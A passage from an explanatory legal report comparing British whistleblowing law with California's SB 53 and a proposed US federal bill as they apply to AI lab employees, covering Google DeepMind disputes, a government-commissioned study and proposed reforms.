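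The words "failure to appropriately respond" could be a bigger obstacle. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this wording would make a worker prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a lab could cite almost anything it had done as one. The wording also fits first warnings badly, because an engineer who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it cannot yet say that the lab has failed to respond. The British Act does not require workers to show that their employer responded inadequately.

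### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but in July 2026 they proposed a long list of changes, beginning with the removal of those words. Their other main proposals were to:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53
- protect outside evaluators who have access to a lab's systems under a written agreement
- protect public disclosure where other routes have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious
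- forbid contracts that discourage whistleblowing, as well as making them unenforceable
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation
- cover shares explicitly, since the law on unvested equity is unsettled
- fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation

British law has versions of the proposals on state law and public disclosure, but no equivalent of the fine or the 90-day presumption. Both countries have a gap in protection for outside evaluators. In Britain, an evaluator's employee can bring a claim against her employer, but normally not against a lab that cuts off her access because of what she reported.

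### Where the bill stands

The bill has made little formal progress. Its last action, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, was referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues describe this amendment as nearly identical to Grassley's earlier bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate had received it but not yet considered it.

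In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the defence bill passed by the House with a Senate committee's version. As of December 2026, there is no sign that the whistleblower protections have become law through either the defence bill or S.1792. S.1792 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

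### Could a London employee use either text?

A London employee of an American lab probably could not use SB 53. Gantt reads it as covering California-based employees, and Californian courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

The federal bill does not mention work abroad, and American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Carnero v Boston Scientific* (2006), an appeals court refused to apply a federal whistleblower law to a man who had worked for the company's subsidiaries in Latin America. A researcher on a short secondment from San Francisco to the UK would have a better case than someone hired in London by a British subsidiary.

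The London employee can still rely on a breach of Californian law in a British claim, but she should be careful about reporting it to the Californian Attorney General or a member of Congress. Neither is a prescribed person in Britain, so she would normally have to meet the same conditions as for a disclosure to a newspaper.

The table compares the three texts.

| | The Act | SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) |
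|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, agency staff and some other workers | Frontier developers' employees with responsibility for serious safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Danger without illegality | Danger to anyone's health or safety; environmental damage | Danger from a catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Poor response to a danger to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses |
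| Degree of likelihood | "Likely", which may mean more probable than not | "Foreseeable and material" risk creating a "specific and substantial" danger | "Substantial and specific" danger that AI "may pose" |
| Recipients | Employer, lawyer, prescribed person; press or public on strict conditions | Managers, covered colleagues with power to act, Attorney General, federal authorities | Managers, colleagues with power to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
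| Gagging terms | Void so far as they block a protected disclosure | Developer may not adopt or enforce them against covered disclosures | Contracts cannot waive the bill's rights |
| Remedies | Uncapped compensation; possible reinstatement and interim relief | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

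## What British disputes and studies show, and the reforms proposed

### The DeepMind engineer's claim

No British tribunal appears to have ruled on a safety disclosure by someone at a frontier AI lab. The closest case so far is a claim against Google by a former Google DeepMind research engineer, who has not made his name public. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports tech workers, announced the claim in May 2026.

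According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, the engineer used internal forums, emails and flyers to object to Google's supply of cloud computing to Israel's Ministry of Defence. He also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, asking Google to restore its ban on developing AI for weapons and surveillance. Human resources staff called him to meetings, where he got the strong impression that they did not want him to criticise the policy change or link Google UK to the war in Gaza. He then handed out more flyers, and Google dismissed him. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* puts it in September.

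A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts", but did not offer another one. The spokesperson added that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies. Google could still argue that he broke those policies.

The engineer is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination because of his beliefs, and whistleblowing detriment. For the whistleblowing claim, he relies on the legal obligation heading. He says he warned colleagues and managers that Google was failing in its duty under international law to prevent genocide.

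That duty is awkward to rely on because the Genocide Convention of 1948 places it on states, and section 43B requires a failure by someone who is subject to the obligation. The section also covers the law of another "country or territory", but it is not clear that a treaty counts as such law. He could respond that, after *Babula*, a reasonable mistake about the law may be enough. He might also be able to argue that he was disclosing a crime, because the International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes it an offence in England and Wales to help others commit genocide or war crimes.

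The tribunal will probably have to go through his communications one by one. An email telling a manager which services Google sold, and to whom, could well be a disclosure of information to the employer. A flyer with a slogan probably isn't, and colleagues who pick one up are not the employer. Google could also argue, as the bank did in *Kong*, that it objected to how he campaigned and not to what he disclosed. But his detriment claim has an easier test than a whistleblowing dismissal claim. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a worker can succeed if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how the employer treated him. The meetings with human resources might therefore support a claim even if Google dismissed him mainly for another reason.

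As of December 2026 there is no sign of a ruling, and there will be none if the parties settle. A first judgment would not bind other tribunals, though a decision on appeal would. Even a first judgment could show how tribunals treat posts on staff forums, and whether an AI company's employees can base a disclosure on what a customer does with the company's products. It would not help much in the case of the engineer who estimates a 2 per cent yearly chance of mass casualties. The DeepMind claim is about military use and alleged violations that were already happening, so the tribunal has no reason to decide what "likely" means or how to treat a forecast about an unsafe model.

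The discrimination claim may be more useful to AI safety researchers than it looks. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change, and in the moral duties that follow from it, could qualify for protection. A researcher with a serious and coherent belief that advanced AI endangers humanity could try the same argument without having to fit her concern under section 43B. If it succeeded, the claim would protect her for holding and reasonably expressing the belief, but probably not for disclosing confidential test results.

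### Lifetime bans on criticism

A second dispute at DeepMind is closer to AI safety. The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff in London were protesting against a contract term that bans them from criticising the company for life. Two researchers had resigned in October over Google's military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that the resignations led British colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause.

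*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal group to discuss the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*. One said the public often learns about harms and potential harms only because staff speak out. Another thought the clause was there "to basically intimidate people", even if Google could not enforce it.

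In a partial concession, Google will no longer impose the restriction on new hires after they leave, but existing contracts will stay the same, IBTimes UK reported. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees. The researchers want Google to change existing contracts as well.

Section 43J overrides the clause only for protected disclosures, so whether it helps a former employee depends on what she wants to say. If she writes in a newspaper that Google should not sell AI to armies, she is giving an opinion about company policy, and the clause still binds her. If she gives a journalist test results showing that a released model helps people make biological weapons, after her managers ignored the same results, she has a good chance of escaping the clause. Most people who leave a lab would probably want to give an interview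 that mixes facts with opinions, which is much harder to judge.

Google's assurance helps the first of these people more than section 43J does, because it does not depend on what she says. But it is weaker than a change to her contract, because Google might be able to withdraw it by giving reasonable notice. If she had already spoken out in reliance on a clear promise, a court would probably not let Google sue her for what she had said. The promise also does not help current employees, and former employees must still keep Google's secrets. Amending the old contracts to match the new ones would remove most of this uncertainty.

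### What the government's study found

These two disputes concern one company. The main source of evidence about how the Act works more generally is Grant Thornton's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, which the government commissioned. The accountancy firm gathered evidence between September and December 2023, but the study was not published until July 2025. One member of the House of Lords called the result "frankly, jaw-dropping", according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025).

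The researchers examined figures from prescribed persons and collected the views of people with experience of the system. They found that more employers had set up internal whistleblowing arrangements, although the law does not require it. But participants said that many organisations lacked the skills or staff to handle reports. The law firm BDBF notes in *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* that an employer's response often depends on its resources and willingness to investigate. The legal definitions also confused people, which could put them off raising a concern.

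Reports to prescribed persons had been rising since 2018, but three sectors accounted for 96 per cent of them. Grant Thornton found no dedicated prescribed person for technology, retail, construction or manufacturing. Workers with no obvious regulator will make few such reports whatever their employers do, so the small number from other sectors doesn't show that companies there behave better.

The study covered the whole economy and finished collecting evidence before the Right to Warn letter appeared, so it can't show how often AI lab staff keep quiet about a danger. It does show that AI workers share the problem of a missing regulator with people in shops and on building sites. Parliament could therefore fix this problem by naming a body for AI or by creating one for every sector without one.

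### What tribunal figures can show

According to *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026), whistleblowing claims have risen sharply, but experts disagree about why. More workers may know their rights, companies may be behaving worse, or AI may have made claims quicker to write.

The law also gives people a reason to add whistleblowing to an ordinary dismissal claim, because whistleblowing claims are exempt from the two-year qualifying period and the cap on compensation. The number of whistleblowing claims may fall when those rules change in January 2027, even if workers are raising just as many concerns.

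Success rates are also hard to interpret because many claims never reach a judgment. If 100 workers claim, 70 settle or withdraw, and 6 of the remaining 30 win, the success rate is 6 per cent of claims but 20 per cent of hearings. Some of the 70 may have received a good settlement, while others may have run out of money. National figures sort claims by legal category, not by type of company, so they can't be used to estimate an AI lab worker's chances.

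### The duty to investigate

The Act punishes retaliation but doesn't require employers to investigate the concerns raised, and the charity Protect wants to change that. In an open letter, Protect (2025) reported that 40 per cent of callers to its advice line in 2024 said they had been ignored. It also estimated that ignoring whistleblowers cost the public £426 million across cases such as the collapse of the contractor Carillion, the Post Office scandal and the Lucy Letby hospital case.

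The first figure probably overstates how often employers ignore concerns, because people whose managers respond well have less reason to call a helpline. The second is the cost of some failures, and nobody knows how much of that cost a legal duty would have prevented. The underlying complaint is still fair, particularly for AI, because an engineer who reports that a model gives usable weapons instructions mainly wants someone to check her results before release.

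Supporters came close to getting the duty into the Employment Rights Act 2025. On 16 July 2025 the Lords debated an amendment requiring ministers to make regulations that would oblige employers to take "reasonable steps to investigate" disclosures made to them and would make more dismissals after a protected disclosure count as unfair. The Lords added the proposal to the bill, and it appeared as Amendment 46 in the list published that September, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood discusses in *The Employment Rights Bill*. The final Act does not include it.

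In February 2026, the employment minister Kate Dearden nevertheless said that the whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as it should", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). In April, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, she promised a consultation in the summer, but it opened on 12 October.

A duty to investigate would not require a lab to delay a release. The lab could examine the engineer's results, decide that her 2 per cent estimate was far too high and publish the model. But it would probably have to record that decision, and the record could help her in a later tribunal claim or help a regulator if something went wrong.

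### Wider protection and a new public body

Protect also wants the Act to cover more people, including job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed. The courts are unlikely to extend it to them. According to Protect, the Court of Appeal refused in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* to protect job applicants outside the NHS because Parliament had considered the question in 2015. A separate consultation on employment status, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), opened on 14 October and might help freelance model testers.

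Others want an Office of the Whistleblower, an independent public body to protect people who speak up. Law360's *UK Whistleblowing Reform Now* (2025) reported that a bill to create one last came before Parliament in December 2024. Participants in the Grant Thornton study suggested a similar body that could investigate retaliation and fine employers (*Appendices A to K*). That would be a big change for a lab worker, who must now bring and pay for her own case against a very rich company.

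A general office would have to deal with hospitals, banks and building sites as well as AI. It might not have anyone who could assess a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons, so it would need to be able to pass technical evidence to the AI Security Institute. One objection is the expense of a new public body when dozens of regulators already take whistleblowing reports. The same money might do more for AI safety if the government spent it on giving the Institute a formal role in receiving disclosures.

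Participants also proposed protecting people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. The Act protects disclosures, so it does not cover an engineer who silently refuses to switch off a safety filter. She should tell her manager why she is refusing and what danger she thinks the instruction would create.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most prominent call for AI reform comes from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee about leaving over safety concerns, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

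Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. The committee also criticised the lack of independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a dangerous release. It suggested that the law may need to require AI developers to prevent harm.

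Closing some of those other gaps might help whistleblowers as much as amending the Act. If Parliament required labs to report serious incidents, an employee who disclosed that her lab had hidden one could use the legal obligation heading without having to prove that anyone was likely to be hurt. A duty to prevent harm could do the same for the policy researcher whose lab skipped its promised tests. If Parliament chose a public body to enforce these duties, that body would be the natural prescribed person for AI.

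The committee's views do not bind the government, which normally replies to such reports within two months.

### What the government is asking

According to Osborne Clarke, the government's consultation, *Whistleblowing*, considers whether to clarify that the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks and corruption. The most important word to clarify is "likely". The government could issue guidance that AI dangers fall under the health or safety heading, but this could not stop a tribunal from reading "likely" as "more probable than not". A new category for AI might not help either if it kept the same word, and lawyers might use it to argue that earlier disclosures about AI had not qualified.

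A simpler change would be to borrow "potentially harmful" from section 100. That wording would cover the engineer's forecast and also help workers in other industries. Parliament could exclude trivial risks by requiring the potential harm to be serious, much as the American test requires a "substantial" danger.

The table shows the other main options for employment law.

| Subject | Present rule | Option under consultation | Effect at an AI lab |
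|---|---|---|---|
| Internal procedures | No general duty to have them | Duty to have procedures and follow up disclosures, possibly for private employers with 50 or more staff | The lab must assess a warning, but need not agree with it |
| Reports to a prescribed person | Worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true | Remove this requirement | Forecasts become easier to report, if a suitable body exists |
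| Trade unions | No separate route | Add one | Staff could take a concern to their union |
| Interim relief | Apply within 7 days of dismissal | 14 days | More time to find a lawyer |
| People covered | Workers and some others | Add further groups | Could help freelancers, depending on the groups |

The union option is timely because DeepMind's British staff asked management in May 2026 to recognise two unions, according to Computer Weekly. Members of one, the Communication Workers Union, had voted 98 per cent in favour. At present, a worker who gives a union official confidential safety results would normally have to meet the strict conditions for wider disclosure, unless she was getting legal advice.

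Employers may object to the cost of following up every complaint. The government's proposal partly addresses this by requiring employers to take only reasonable and proportionate steps to assess a disclosure and decide what to do. A formal investigation would not always be necessary, and penalties would be civil, not criminal. The 50-employee threshold would spare small firms, but it could exempt a small company that tests dangerous models. Whether it exempted an American lab with a small London office could depend on whether the lab had to count its staff worldwide.

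Some employees will complain because they are angry or want a payout. A duty to follow up could make a lab spend time on such complaints, but the lab could close the weak ones quickly. The government does not plan to remove the public interest test, so private grievances would still fail. A separate plan to let the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime has caused more heated argument. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *'Moral hazard'*, reported lawyers' warnings that the rewards could backfire. Payments might, for instance, tempt an employee to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The government would pay only for significant, original information that led to successful enforcement against a company. A warning about model safety would not qualify unless it also exposed an economic crime, such as a fraud on investors.

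Confidentiality is the most serious objection for AI labs. A report about a dangerous model may contain trade secrets, or instructions that would help an attacker. An American policy paper, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, replies that lawmakers can protect whistleblowers while guarding trade secrets. The best way to do that in Britain would be to name a recipient with secure systems and expert staff. Without one, a worker whose lab ignores her has to choose among a council, an MP and the press, none of which is suited to receive instructions for making a biological weapon.

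The government expects to respond in 2027 and has set no date for any change in the law.
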